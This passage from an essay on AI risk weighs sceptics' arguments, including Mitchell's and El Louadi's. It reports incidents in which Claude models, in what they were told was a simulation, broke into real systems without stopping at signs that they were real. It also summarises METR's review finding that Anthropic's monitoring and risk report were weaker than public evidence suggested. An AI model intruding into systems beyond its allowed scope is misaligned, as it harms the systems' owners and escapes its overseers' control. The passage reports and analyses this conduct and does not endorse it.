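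These incidents also bear on Mitchell's main reason for dismissing the fears. She argued that general intelligence is tightly integrated, so a machine that had it would also have the common sense and social judgement to restrain how it pursued a goal. She cited Douglas Hofstadter's guess that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast, since people can't use their neurons to total a grocery bill. Today's models can write a short program to add the numbers and run it almost at once, so they combine verbal skill with a computer's speed more easily than he expected. The Claude models in these incidents were skilled enough to break into real systems but lacked the judgement to stop when there were signs that the systems were real.

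Mitchell could reply that she would expect this of machines without general intelligence. That would preserve her theory, but it would be less reassuring than her 2019 essay, because she would be conceding that a machine can be skilled enough to do damage before it has any common sense to restrain it.

A better reply from sceptics is that the models were following Anthropic's instructions in what it had told them was a simulation, and that a human tester with the same instructions might have made the same mistake. The models weren't trying to gain power or avoid being switched off. Better network security would have prevented all four break-ins. Models that behave this way are still far from being machines that want to get rid of people and can do so.

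This reply works against people who treat the incidents as proof that catastrophe is coming, but less well against the more modest claim that developers can't yet reliably make AI act with care. METR tested a version of that claim in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that misalignment in Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

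METR judged that the risk was low, and sceptics can fairly cite that. But a risk that is low because the models are not capable enough will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

The fears are "unsubstantiated" in one sense, because nobody has shown that superintelligence will probably destroy humanity, and El Louadi has good reason to object to near certainty. But people can reasonably prepare for a disaster that will probably not happen, as they do when they insure a house against fire. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. Such numbers are guesses, but to dismiss the fears, a critic has to argue that the true chance is far lower, and the evidence from 2026 makes that harder.
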